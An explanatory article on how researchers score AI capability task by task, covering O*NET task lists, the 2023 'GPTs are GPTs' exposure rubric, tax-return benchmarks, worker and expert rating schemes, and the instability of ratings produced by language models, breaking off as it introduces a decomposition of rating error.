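# Task-level measures of AI capability, and how their validity decays as models change

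## What is a task-level measure of AI capability?

A task-level measure of AI capability is a score for how well an AI system does one task, or how much it helps a person do it. A task here means a unit of work with a recognisable result, such as a finished tax return. It differs from a skill, which a worker brings to many tasks. Researchers usually score every task on a long list, then combine the scores into a figure for an occupation, a field of work or an AI model. Economists use the combined figures to study which jobs AI might change, and AI companies and independent testers use them to compare models.

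O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, is a common source of task lists for occupations. The US Department of Labor sponsors this public database, which profiles 923 occupations and draws on workers, occupational experts, job postings, machine learning and other sources. The current release of its *Task Statements* has 18,838 tasks, each belonging to exactly one occupation. A task is "core" if it scores at least 67% for relevance to the occupation and averages at least 3.0 for importance; the rest are "supplemental".

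O*NET OnLine, the database's public website, lists twelve tasks for tax preparers, including interviewing clients, explaining tax law, checking forms that other people filled in and scheduling appointments. The list also includes preparing tax returns, simple or complex, for individuals and small businesses. This task is a good first example because researchers have measured AI on it in very different ways.

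### Five ways to measure one task

The easiest way to measure AI capability on a task is to ask people to judge it. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) had raters read short descriptions of work and judge whether a language model would cut the time needed by at least half, with no loss of quality. They called work that passes this test "exposed". Because nobody has to perform the tasks, the method could cover all of the roughly 19,000 then in O*NET. Singulariki's web page *Prepare or assist in preparing simple to complex tax returns for individuals*, which gathers public data on that one task, gives the task's 2023 label as exposed, but only with extra software built on top of the model.

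A second way is to have a model do the work and grade the result. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave four models the complete financial details of 51 invented taxpayers and compared the main lines of each tax form the models completed with the correct return. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32% of the returns entirely right.

A third measure is based on human working time. Researchers record how long skilled people take to complete many different tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time, which they call its time horizon. Task length is measured in minutes or hours, so a tax return and a software repair can be compared on the same scale.

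Raters can also score what a task demands, without considering any particular AI model. O*NET lists the abilities that tax preparers need, including number facility, deductive reasoning, oral comprehension and near vision. That list describes the whole occupation, so a rater would still have to judge how much of each ability a tax return requires. The appeal of this approach is that a new model doesn't change the arithmetic a return requires.

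Finally, one can measure whether people use AI for the task. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Anthropic's AI models by the work they concern. According to Singulariki, it puts this task at 0.003% of AI-use records. The share is small partly because O*NET lists so many tasks. If use were spread evenly over them, each would get only about 0.005%. The figure is a share of AI conversations, not of tax returns, so it doesn't measure how many tax preparers use AI.

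So the same task is exposed to AI, was a third solved in 2025, and is one that people use AI for rather lightly. These findings are consistent because they come from measuring different things.

### The parts of a score

Even two scores of the same kind can differ for reasons that have little to do with the model. Every score depends on a task, a reference system (the AI system, including any tools, assumed in the scoring), a quality standard, a rater or grader, and a date. Changing any of these can change the score, but headlines rarely mention more than one or two.

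A claim about "AI and tax" can leave the task unclear, because it could rest on any of three tests that measure different things. Bock and colleagues split tax filing into collecting the documents, entering the information and calculating the return, and they tested only the calculation. *TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab, comes closer to the job because it withholds some of the facts. The AI system has to notice the gap and question a simulated taxpayer, who answers only what it asks. Claude Opus 5.5 got every checked field right in 64.0% of cases, the highest rate of any model tested. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) uses research questions like those a corporate tax department handles.

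A task-level measure has to specify the reference system, including any tools the model can use and how it uses them. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) reran the TaxCalcBench cases with newer models and newer tax rules. OpenAI's GPT-6 got 38% of returns right on its own and 66% when it could search the web. When it translated the tax forms into a computer program that did the calculations, the score rose to 95%, and it reached 100% once GPT-6 could test the program on worked examples and repair it. The program scores move in steps of 2.5 points and the others in steps of 2, so they probably rest on slightly different numbers of returns, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain.

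The score also depends on how strictly the returns are graded. GPT-6 alone scores 38% when only error-free returns count, 54% when small discrepancies are allowed, and 83% when each cell of the form is scored separately. A mistake near the top of a tax form carries into the lines below it, so a model can get most cells right even when most of its returns contain an error. Some of the mistakes are tiny. Bock and colleagues describe a case in which a model calculated a tax of $2,789 instead of $2,792 because it applied percentages to income brackets when the official instructions require a lookup table. The tax authority wants the exact figure, but the score that allows small discrepancies is better for someone who only wants to know whether to expect a refund.

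The choice of standard can also change how models rank. On Vals AI's test, the leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, scores 77.64% with partial credit and 49.22% if an answer must satisfy every item on the grader's list. Kimi K3 scores below Grok 4.6 with partial credit but slightly above it when every item is required.

The answers used for grading can also be wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) re-examined the answer key for 300 tax problems and corrected a rule about a line that must not fall below zero. The correction changed 27 answers, so a model's score on the same outputs could rise or fall by up to nine percentage points. Han and colleagues found a similar error in a reference program, which gave widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit where the tax instructions allow $200,000.

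Most of the later sections depend on the date, which applies to the task as well as to the model. The best score in the 2025 test was 32%. In October 2026 the best score without web search or program-writing was 40%. The eight-point difference doesn't measure a year's progress, because the two tests used different tax rules. The first used the rules for tax year 2024, and Bock and colleagues had picked models whose training data was recent enough to include them. The second used the rules for 2025, which had changed. A model that has not seen the new rules must look them up, which may be why web search helped so much.

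### Why tasks, and whether work divides into them

Earlier automation researchers often asked whether computers could take over an entire occupation. But people with the same job title do a mixture of tasks, some easy to automate and some hard. *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017) found that accounting for the range of tasks within occupations lowered the estimated share of US jobs at risk from 38% to 9%. Both figures are old and concern earlier technology, but the size of the drop explains why researchers switched from measuring occupations to measuring tasks. Tasks are also easier to grade, since a tax return completed by a model can be checked against an answer key, while a tax preparer's whole job can't be set as a test.

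The main doubt about this approach is that work may not divide neatly into separate tasks. In O*NET's list of twelve tasks for tax preparers, one is to compute the tax owed and complete the entries on the forms, and another is to prepare tax returns. It seems impossible to do the second without the first, so a count of "exposed tasks" counts much of the same work twice. Interviewing clients is also listed separately, even though what belongs on the return depends on what the client mentions in the interview.

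Eloundou and colleagues raised the problem themselves. They wrote that some tasks depend on others, that a list may omit unstated skills that a job requires, and that if the breakdown into tasks misrepresents how people work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, go further and argue that a list includes only what someone can itemise and leaves out the judgment, trust and relationships that connect the items. They also cite a 2026 economic model by Demirer and colleagues, in which AI takes over runs of neighbouring steps and firms regroup the remaining steps into new jobs. If that is right, a task's position in the sequence matters as well as its score. For example, a person may keep doing a step that AI does well because people still do the steps before and after it.

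This doubt weakens totals more than single scores. A 38% success rate on tax returns still measures performance on tax returns, whatever else the job involves. An estimate of the share of a tax preparer's work that AI could speed up is less reliable, because it depends on the list of tasks being the whole job. Testers can partly fix this by combining tasks, as DAPLab did when it made the interview part of the tax return task.

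### Reliability and validity

One way to judge these scores is by their reliability, which is how far repeated ratings, or different raters, give the same result. In the 2023 exposure study, human raters and GPT-4 agreed on 82.1% of judgments about whether a task was exposed, counting help from added software. Each rated roughly half of all tasks as exposed, so two raters guessing at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The actual agreement was much higher, but they still disagreed on almost one task in five.

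Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular use of a score, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and not for another. For example, TaxCalcBench is reasonable evidence about whether a model can calculate a simple tax return. Its low scores in 2025 also supported the conclusion that AI could not yet file a person's taxes unaided, since filing requires that calculation. But even a perfect score would not be enough to conclude that AI can file taxes, because the test supplies all the documents and facts that a real filer has to gather.

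High reliability doesn't guarantee validity. Raters who share a mistaken idea of what tax preparers do will agree with one another perfectly well.

### Level and rank order

A set of scores has a level, which is how high the scores are, and a rank order, which is which tasks or occupations score higher than others. Three occupations from the human ratings of Eloundou and colleagues show the difference. The first column gives the percentage of tasks that a language model alone would speed up enough to count as exposed. The second column adds, at half weight, tasks that would need added software to reach that speedup.

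| Occupation | Model alone | With added software at half weight |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 76.5 | 82.4 |
| Survey researchers | 75.0 | 84.4 |
| Public relations specialists | 66.7 | 80.6 |

Software raises the scores of all three occupations, but by different amounts, so their order changes. Survey researchers overtake interpreters, and public relations specialists stay third but nearly close the gap.

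Whether the rank order or the level of the scores matters depends on the question. An agency deciding which occupations to study first needs the rank order, and can use scores even if they are all too low. An economist estimating how many working hours AI could save needs the level. When a better model appears, the level of the old scores will almost certainly be out of date, but their order may still be correct.

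### Capability, use and employment

A high capability score is compatible with job growth, though readers often take such scores for forecasts about jobs. In 2023, human raters judged 100% of tax preparers' tasks exposed once they counted added software. Yet O*NET OnLine puts employment in the occupation at 90,600 in 2024, with official projections of 5% to 6% growth by 2034, faster than average. The projection could turn out wrong, but it doesn't conflict with the exposure score, because Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure without separating technology that helps a worker from technology that replaces one. If returns take half the time, a firm might employ fewer preparers, charge less and attract more clients, or shorten its staff's hours during tax season.

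AI affects employment through its use, which depends on cost, regulation, habit and trust as well as capability. A firm may leave a capable system unused, and its workers may use a poor one every day.

Studies built on exposure scores have so far found positive, negative and neutral effects on employment, according to *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers*, a 2026 review from Equitable Growth, a US research organisation. Most cannot separate the effects of AI from other changes in the economy. One well-known study linked exposure to weak employment growth among early-career workers, but a later version attributed the declines before 2024 to the wider economy.

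Lund and colleagues find that policy analyses still use the 2023 scores to assess which workers need protection and which regions are at risk. The original raters answered a narrower question about how much time an early-2023 language model could save on a task.

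## How does a rubric turn task descriptions into scores?

Eloundou and colleagues had raters judge time savings using a rubric, a set of written rules for assigning a score or label. By 2023, researchers had been rating jobs' potential for automation for about a decade. Their schemes differ in what they rate, who does the rating and what counts as a high score, but most start from O*NET data. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in _Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System_, reviewed 19 studies of AI's effect on work and found that 16 used it.

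### Earlier schemes

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, rated whole occupations. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the O*NET descriptions of 70 occupations, chosen because they felt surest about them. They gave an occupation a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, assuming plenty of data, and a 0 otherwise. They then fitted a statistical model relating these labels to nine O*NET variables that describe things machines were bad at, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They used the model to estimate a probability of automation for all 702 occupations. Those with a probability above 0.7 made up 47% of US employment.

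Frey and Osborne checked the model by training it on half of their labels and having it predict the other half, and they repeated this a hundred times. It scored 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. So the labels followed a consistent pattern, but nobody could check whether they were right until employers had automated the jobs, or had tried and failed.

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, rated smaller pieces of work, which O*NET calls "detailed work activities". O*NET links many of its tasks to these activities, which are more general than tasks and can apply to several occupations. The researchers had crowd workers judge 2,069 activities against 23 statements, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". An activity scored higher, for example, if its results could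 be measured well enough for a machine to learn from them. The researchers averaged the ratings to get each activity's "suitability for machine learning".

Individual tasks scored from 2.38 to 4.48, but half of all occupations scored between 3.40 and 3.50. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that most jobs mix suitable and unsuitable tasks, so machine learning would lead firms to redesign jobs more often than eliminate them. They may well be right, but averaging many noisy ratings would also push occupations' scores towards the middle.

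*Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2021) scores occupations by the abilities they require instead of their tasks. Crowd workers judged how closely each of ten uses of AI, such as image recognition and language modelling, relates to the 52 human abilities in O*NET. An occupation scores high if it relies heavily on abilities closely related to those uses. The method can't score a single task, such as preparing a tax return, because O*NET links abilities to occupations, not to individual tasks. It also doesn't distinguish AI that replaces a worker from AI that helps one.

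Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, compared the text of O*NET tasks with the text of patents instead of using raters. A program extracted verb-object pairs, such as "diagnose disease", from the titles of AI patents and looked for similar pairs in the task descriptions. It found 8,000 pairs in 16,400 AI patents, according to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*. One advantage of this method is that Webb could test it on older technologies, and employment and wages did later fall in occupations that scored high for exposure to software and industrial robots. However, a patent shows only that someone thought an invention was worth protecting, so a high score could reflect inventions that never worked.

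These schemes don't agree very well with the 2023 exposure scores. Eloundou and colleagues found that the earlier measures and wages together explained roughly 60% to 72% of the variation in exposure between occupations. Frey and Osborne's probabilities had a slightly negative association with exposure after controlling for the other measures, probably because they covered physical work that robots might do but a language model can't.

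In 2018, animal scientists had the second-lowest score of any occupation for suitability for machine learning, just above massage therapists. Five years later, human raters put them among the five occupations most exposed to language models. AI had changed a great deal in between, but the question had also changed. A machine may have trouble learning an animal scientist's work from data and still save the scientist a lot of time on reading and writing.

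### The 2023 rubric

Eloundou and colleagues started with the 19,265 tasks and 2,087 detailed work activities then in O*NET. Under their rubric, raters had to imagine OpenAI's most powerful language model, which worked only with text, could handle up to 2,000 words of context and had no information from the past year unless the user supplied it. They also had to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop and the usual software.

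The test was whether a model could halve the time a task takes at equal quality, meaning that whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. Eloundou and colleagues called the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They wanted one that raters could easily apply, and set it fairly high because they expected real savings to fall short of the raters' estimates. When they tried the threshold themselves, applying it was close to judging whether the AI could do the core of the task or nearly all of it.

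| Label | What would halve the time | Example in the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nothing the rubric covers | Repairing equipment after an inspection |
| E1 | The language model alone | Applying theoretical expertise to create new technology |
| E2 | The model with added software | Prescribing medication such as antihistamines |
| E3 | The model with image capabilities | Reading text from PDFs |

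Eloundou and colleagues used E3 only to make labelling easier and counted it as E2 in their results.

The boundary between E1 and E2 partly reflects the technical limits of early 2023. Summarising a medium-length document is E1, but summarising one of more than 2,000 words is E2, because getting around the model's length limit would have required extra software. An E2 label is also a prediction, since raters could give it when it was "easy to imagine" software that would save the time, whether or not anyone had written it.

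Several of the examples are debatable. The E1 example in the table is a computer scientist's task, rated E1 on the grounds that a model can learn the theory in training and take the rest from its input. That seems generous for a 2023 model. Making a restaurant reservation gets E2, although booking software already existed, because someone could connect a language model to it. Prescribing medication gets E2 even though a doctor must still make the final decision.

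Negotiating a contract is also E2, because each side could write down its position and have a model look for a compromise. But a different rule gives E0 to any task that needs a lot of human interaction, so a rater could reasonably choose either label. Unsurprisingly, human raters and GPT-4 often disagreed about negotiations and meetings. They also disagreed about decisions and counselling, where people expect human judgment, and about tasks that existing technology already handles.

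### Who applied it

People rated all the detailed work activities but only some of the tasks. Eloundou and colleagues labelled the clearly physical activities themselves and left the rest to contractors who had reviewed GPT models' output for OpenAI. The researchers then derived most task labels from the labels of each task's activities.

This greatly reduced the amount of rating needed, but activities can be too general to rate well. "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier cashing cheques and an online merchant emailing a customer to confirm an order. A language model could plausibly help much more with the email. The human raters mostly didn't know which occupation an activity came from, so they couldn't account for the difference. Where disagreement was large, Eloundou and colleagues collected more labels for tasks and showed raters the occupation.

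They also had an early version of GPT-4 rate every task together with its occupation. They first adjusted the wording of its rubric to make its answers better match a sample of human labels, and this adjustment produced some of the later agreement between GPT-4 and people. They used the human labels for their main results but didn't treat either set as the truth.

The human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations. Eloundou and colleagues called this a basic limitation of the study, since the raters might misjudge how reliable a model would be in a job they had never done. The best raters would be people who do the work or at least know it in depth.

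### From labels to an occupation's score

To score an occupation, Eloundou and colleagues combined its task labels in three ways:

- alpha = E1
- beta = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- zeta = E1 + E2

Here E1 and E2 are the shares of the occupation's tasks with each label, with core tasks weighted twice as much as supplemental ones. Alpha counts only tasks the model can speed up by itself. Zeta also counts tasks that added software could speed up. Beta gives E2 tasks half weight, since a firm has to invest in software before it benefits from them. The half weight is a choice, and a later section examines how much depends on it.

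An invented occupation, a records assistant with four tasks, shows the arithmetic.

| Task | Type | Weight | Label | Adds to alpha | Adds to beta | Adds to zeta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise short reports | Core | 2 | E1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Search the organisation's files | Core | 2 | E2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Look up recent news | Supplemental | 1 | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Repair shelving | Supplemental | 1 | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
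| Total | | 6 | | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |

Dividing each total by the combined weight of 6 gives an alpha of 0.33, a beta of 0.58 and a zeta of 0.83. With equal weights for all four tasks, the scores would be 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Eloundou and colleagues used double weights for some results and equal weights for others, including their list of the most exposed occupations, so anyone comparing figures has to check which weights each one uses.

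A beta of 0.58 doesn't mean that AI could save 58% of the assistant's time or speed up 58% of the tasks. The formula would give repairing shelves the same weight even if it took most of the week. Very different jobs can also have the same beta. An occupation with only E2 tasks scores 0.5, and so does one with half its weight on E1 tasks and half on E0. Workers in the first wouldn't save much time until the software exists, while those in the second could immediately save time on their E1 tasks but would never save any on the rest. Eloundou and colleagues admitted that their weighting produced some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers. They also tried weighting tasks by O*NET's importance ratings, but their findings hardly changed.

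### How well people and GPT-4 agreed

Agreement rate and correlation are two common ways to compare GPT-4's ratings with the human ones. The agreement rate is the share of tasks on which they gave the same score. The correlation is close to 1 if the tasks that people score high also get high scores from GPT-4, and close to 0 if the two sets of scores are unrelated. The last column in this table gives the agreement rate to expect if GPT-4 and the human raters had assigned labels at random, with each using every label as often as they actually did.

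| Score | Agreement | Correlation | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 80.8% | 0.223 | about 75% |
| Beta | 65.6% | 0.591 | about 39% |
| Zeta | 82.1% | 0.654 | about 50% |

Alpha has a high agreement rate but a very low correlation because most tasks score zero on it, since E0 and E2 both count as zero. People gave E1 to about 15% of tasks and GPT-4 to about 14%. Two raters who both give mostly zeros will usually agree, even if they assign their few E1s at random.

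If people give E1 to 150 of 1,000 tasks, GPT-4 gives it to 140, and the two agree on 808 tasks in total, then both say E1 on about 49 and both say something else on about 759. GPT-4 therefore gives E1 to only about a third of the tasks that people considered directly exposed. That is more than the 21 or so expected by chance, but it is weak support for a claim about any particular task.

Agreement on beta is 27 points above chance, compared with 6 for alpha, even though beta's raw agreement rate is lower. Beta has three possible values, so two raters are less likely to match by accident. Correlation also treats a disagreement between 0.5 and 1 as smaller than one between 0 and 1, while the agreement rate counts both as misses. People and GPT-4 largely agreed on which tasks AI could speed up somehow, but agreed much less on which ones a language model could speed up alone.

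When GPT-4 rated the tasks again with a slightly reworded rubric, 8.9% of its alpha scores changed. That is a lot when only about 14% of tasks had the E1 label to begin with.

Some of these disagreements cancel out in an occupation's average, and the human and GPT-4 scores for occupations look much more alike. They still differ among the highest scores. On zeta, people rated 15 occupations as fully exposed, while GPT-4 rated 86 that way. GPT-4 also gave mathematicians an alpha of 100%, but the highest alpha that people gave any occupation was 76.5%.

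### The headline figures

The study's best-known results, both based on beta, are that 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and that 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. An occupation needs only one task in ten labeled E1, or one in five labeled E2, to reach 10% on beta. The 80% figure therefore doesn't mean that AI could do 80% of work or that it threatens 80% of workers.

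The share of workers with at least half of their tasks exposed depends heavily on the formula. It is about 3% on alpha, 19% on beta and 49% on zeta, so someone could cite the same study to argue that language models affect hardly anyone or that they affect half the workforce. The difference comes almost entirely from how each formula counts tasks that require software people had yet to build in 2023. About 15% of individual tasks were exposed to the model alone, and between 47% and 56% were exposed once raters allowed for added software.

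Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed, which earlier work on machine learning hadn't found. Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and roof bolters in mines, had no tasks that either people or GPT-4 rated as exposed.

Eloundou and colleagues did not forecast when firms would adopt the technology. They warned that the results might not carry over to other countries, and that new capabilities could change the labels. They also expected some seemingly exposed tasks to turn out harder than they looked.

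### Asking about automation or human involvement

The 2023 exposure scores don't separate AI that replaces a worker from AI that helps one. Raters in other schemes answer a different question, meant to separate the two.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, scores tasks from 0 to 1 for how far generative AI could automate them. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) produced the current version from Polish data in *Generative AI and jobs*. They used nearly 30,000 tasks and more than 50,000 human assessments, according to Harrington's *What ILO’s Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs*. They compared a survey with the views of international experts, who discussed the ratings over several rounds, according to a summary from Aix-Marseille Université. They then built an AI assistant to predict scores for tasks in the international classification of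 occupations. Most countries' scores are therefore extrapolated from Polish answers, though the expert rounds were meant to remove anything peculiar to Poland.

A scale from 0 to 1 keeps information that a 50% threshold loses. Under the 2023 rubric, a task that AI shortens by 40% gets the same E0 as one it can't help with at all. But most people can picture a task taking half as long, while it's much harder to say why an automation score should be 0.6 rather than 0.5.

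The ILO study sorts occupations into four levels of exposure. *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) reports that about 25% of workers worldwide are in one of these levels and 3.3% are in the highest. These figures are compatible with the 80% for the United States because they cover the whole world and concern automation, and the ILO scheme also has a separate category for "minimal exposure" (chart by Gmyrek, in *Occupational exposure to Generative AI*).

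Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked how much human involvement a task needs when an AI agent takes part in it. By an agent they meant a program that plans its own steps and uses software tools but can't act physically. Their Human Agency Scale has five levels:

- H1: the agent handles the task alone.
- H2: it needs a little human input to do its best work.
- H3: person and agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
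- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: it can't function without continuous human involvement.

Between January and May 2025, 1,500 workers in 104 occupations rated a total of 844 tasks from their own jobs. They first gave a short spoken interview about their work, and they had to confirm that they knew a task before rating it. This partly solves the problem of raters who don't know the jobs. Since workers may not know what AI can do, Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI experts rate the same tasks, with at least two experts per task. The experts' agreement on human involvement was only moderate, at 0.511 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

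Workers and experts chose the same level for 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts for 47.5%, and less for the remaining quarter or so. Shao and colleagues describe the workers' ratings as the level they desire, and conclude that workers generally want more involvement than the technology requires. But the workers were asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so some may have chosen more involvement because they had a lower opinion of AI than the experts did.

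The workers also rated how much they wanted AI to do each task for them, and these ratings varied far more between people than between tasks. After Shao and colleagues adjusted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks accounted for only about 5% of the remaining variation. The survey collected an average of at most about eight ratings per task. With so few, around 70% of the variation in the tasks' average ratings would be noise, so ranking individual tasks by how much workers want them automated wouldn't be very reliable. Conclusions about large groups of tasks are safer. When Shao and colleagues kept only the 238 tasks with the clearest ratings, the overall balance between wanted and unwanted automation hardly changed.

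The ratings for mathematicians show how much a score depends on the question the rubric asks. In 2023, human raters judged all of mathematicians' tasks exposed when they counted added software. In early 2025, AI experts placed mathematicians mostly at H5, as they did only one other occupation, aerospace engineers. Both ratings could have been right at the time, because a tool can halve the time a piece of mathematics takes and still need a mathematician at every step.

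## What changes when language models do the rating?

A task's score depends on the rater as well as the rubric. Eloundou and colleagues used both people and GPT-4 as raters, but many later studies use only language models, mostly because there are too many tasks to rate by hand. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2026) used eight models to score 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 job adverts for the UK Civil Service. At one score a minute, a person would need about 180 years of full-time work to produce as many scores.

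Models can also be more consistent with one another than people are. Fifteen specialists in AI tools for the Civil Service scored 71 tasks for the same study, and their agreement was 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The eight models reached 0.67 on the same kind of scale, though over a different set of tasks.

When language models do the rating, a new model changes both what researchers measure and the instrument they measure it with. If average exposure rises after a researcher switches to a newer rater, AI may have become better at the tasks, or the newer model may simply give higher scores.

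Ledingham and colleagues rescored 10,000 of the adverts with older versions of two of their models. The older versions scored tasks about 0.1 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers consider consistent with AI having improved. But the ranking of jobs also changed. Job scores from the old and new versions correlated at 0.54 for Meta's Llama and 0.36 for Amazon's Nova, compared with 0.68 between two current models from different companies. The scores alone don't show whether AI improved unevenly across jobs or the older models applied the rubric less accurately.

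Researchers can at least keep the rating model from changing without their knowledge. Six of the eight Civil Service raters are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run again later, and *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) presents an exposure index that others can re-estimate. But a fixed model's training data doesn't cover later AI systems, so the prompt would have to describe them.

### The 2023 rubric with newer raters

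Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, kept the 2023 rubric but had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 label the tasks in a recent release of O\*NET. Mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, a 3.6-fold difference, and the models agreed on only 57% to 73% of task labels, according to the summary in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026). Ledingham and colleagues also cite the study's kappa of 0.36 for Gemini and Claude. Kappa corrects for chance, so the agreement between these two models was only about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

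Accounts of the study disagree about what the range from 14% to 51% measures. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* describes it as the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect, which fits a mean exposure of 0.14 to 0.51. Yin's opinion piece for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), describes it as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure". That seems to be a slip, because Northwestern reports a separate range for the share of occupations at high risk, from 3% according to one model to 51% according to another.

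The models' ratings differed on which jobs are exposed as well as how many. Northwestern University reports that Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower, and that ratings also differed for advertising managers and chief executives. In the Civil Service study, the tasks with the most divergent scores were administrative and clerical, and 82% of them belonged to one junior grade. About half the models scored these tasks near zero and the other half scored them high, usually because they interpreted the rubric differently on whether the work needs a person. Senior managers and court clerks both do work that combines documents with dealing with people, and a rater has to decide which part counts.

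Yin and colleagues then checked whether the choice of rater affects research on employment. They used difference-in-differences, a standard method that compares changes over time in more exposed and less exposed groups. The estimated effect for individual workers varied 2.4-fold in size depending on the rater. For counties, the estimates ranged from a statistically significant negative effect to a positive one that wasn't significant.

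In the opinion piece, Yin describes the county result as one model predicting job losses and another predicting gains. This slightly overstates the difference, because the gains were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. One model's ratings gave evidence of losses, while another's gave no clear evidence of losses or gains. That is still a serious problem for anyone who relied on a single model's ratings.

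Some differences in the size of an effect can arise just because models use the rating scale differently. If one model gives every occupation half the score that another does, the estimated effect per point of exposure doubles, even though both models rank the occupations identically. A change of sign can't arise this way, because it requires the models to rate occupations differently relative to one another.

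### Why the errors don't cancel out

Yin and colleagues found that a model's rating errors depend on the kind of job, so a model that underrates one accounting task will probably underrate the next one too. Statisticians call error that is related to the thing under study "non-classical". Random errors would mostly cancel out across an occupation's many tasks. Any that remained would usually make the link between exposure and employment look weaker than it is, but wouldn't reverse it.

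An invented example with three occupations shows how this can reverse a result.

| Occupation | Change in employment | Exposure, rater A | Exposure, rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | −6% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Accountants | +2% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Roofers | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Both raters give the same average exposure, 0.37. But when a straight line is fitted to each rater's scores, a fully exposed occupation does about 8 percentage points worse than an unexposed one under rater A and about 4 points better under rater B. Data on a hundred more occupations of the same three kinds would make each estimate look more precise without bringing the two closer together.

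Replacing ratings with records of AI use doesn't avoid the problem, because each AI service has its own mix of users. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, found that changing only the service behind a usage-based score changed the estimated employment effect by a factor of 1.9. Consumer and business data from the same company gave effects with opposite signs.

### What makes ratings change

In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of the rating process matter most. They took 44 work activities, such as writing short documents, from a British survey of workers. Nine models from three companies rated each activity in each of 25 occupation groups, 1,100 combinations in all. The rubric resembled the 2023 one but set the threshold at a 25% time saving instead of 50%, and the models gave a probability for each exposure label instead of choosing one.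 The researchers have since extended the work to newer models.

The researchers then changed one thing at a time and measured how well a single rating reproduced the order of the 1,100 combinations. A value of 1 would mean the order did not change.

| What changed | Reliability of one rating |
|---|---|
| Random seed, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 |
| Random seed, GPT-4o | 0.891 |
| Wording of the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.845 |
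| Model version, within OpenAI | 0.841 |
| Company | 0.756 |
| Model version, within Google | 0.745 |

The random seed sets the chance element in a model's output, so the top two rows show what happens when a researcher runs the same model on the same prompt again. The order hardly changes. Switching from one Google model to another changed the order as much as switching companies did, so a researcher who checks only repeat runs would miss most of the instability in the ratings.

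A language model can give significantly different scores when the same prompts are run again. Henseke and colleagues note that Skills England, a UK government body, had to revise the scoring for its national skills classification after this happened.

Scores also depend on the prompt, and on some parts of it far more than others. Ledingham and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score 5,623 tasks with eleven versions of a prompt, and compared each change in the scores with the small change from rerunning the original prompt. Removing the numeric bands that define the scale changed scores 27 times as much as a rerun did, and lowered them by 13% on average. Removing the instruction to reason before scoring changed them 12 times as much as a rerun. Giving the model a professional persona made almost no difference. Testing several prompts is therefore most useful when the versions differ in how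 they define the scale.

The level of the scores was much less stable than their order. Any two of the nine models in the British study ranked the combinations fairly similarly, with correlations from 0.74 to 0.92. But the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, while mean exposure ranged only from 0.29 to 0.46. Many jobs have similar scores, so a modest shift can move many of them past 0.5. Similarly, raising the rubric's threshold from a 25% to a 50% time saving cut one rater's share above 0.5 from 29% to 4% but left the order much the same.

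This stability of rank order seems to conflict with Yin's statement, quoted by Northwestern, that the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other". The rubric may explain much of the difference. When Henseke and colleagues gave one of their models the 2023 rubric, its ratings correlated at only 0.57 with those it had produced under the newer rubric, a lower correlation than between any two models using the newer rubric. Three models in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, using a different rubric again, produced occupation scores that correlated at about 0.97. A rubric that demands a single label may exaggerate disagreement, since two models that rate a borderline task almost identically can still give it different labels.

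### What averaging achieves

The most common remedy is to average several ratings. It is not new: *Large Language Models at Work in China's Labor Market* (2023) had three models label each occupation eight times and averaged each model's results. To show what averaging can and can't fix, Henseke and colleagues split each rating into four parts:

rating = G + b + δ + u

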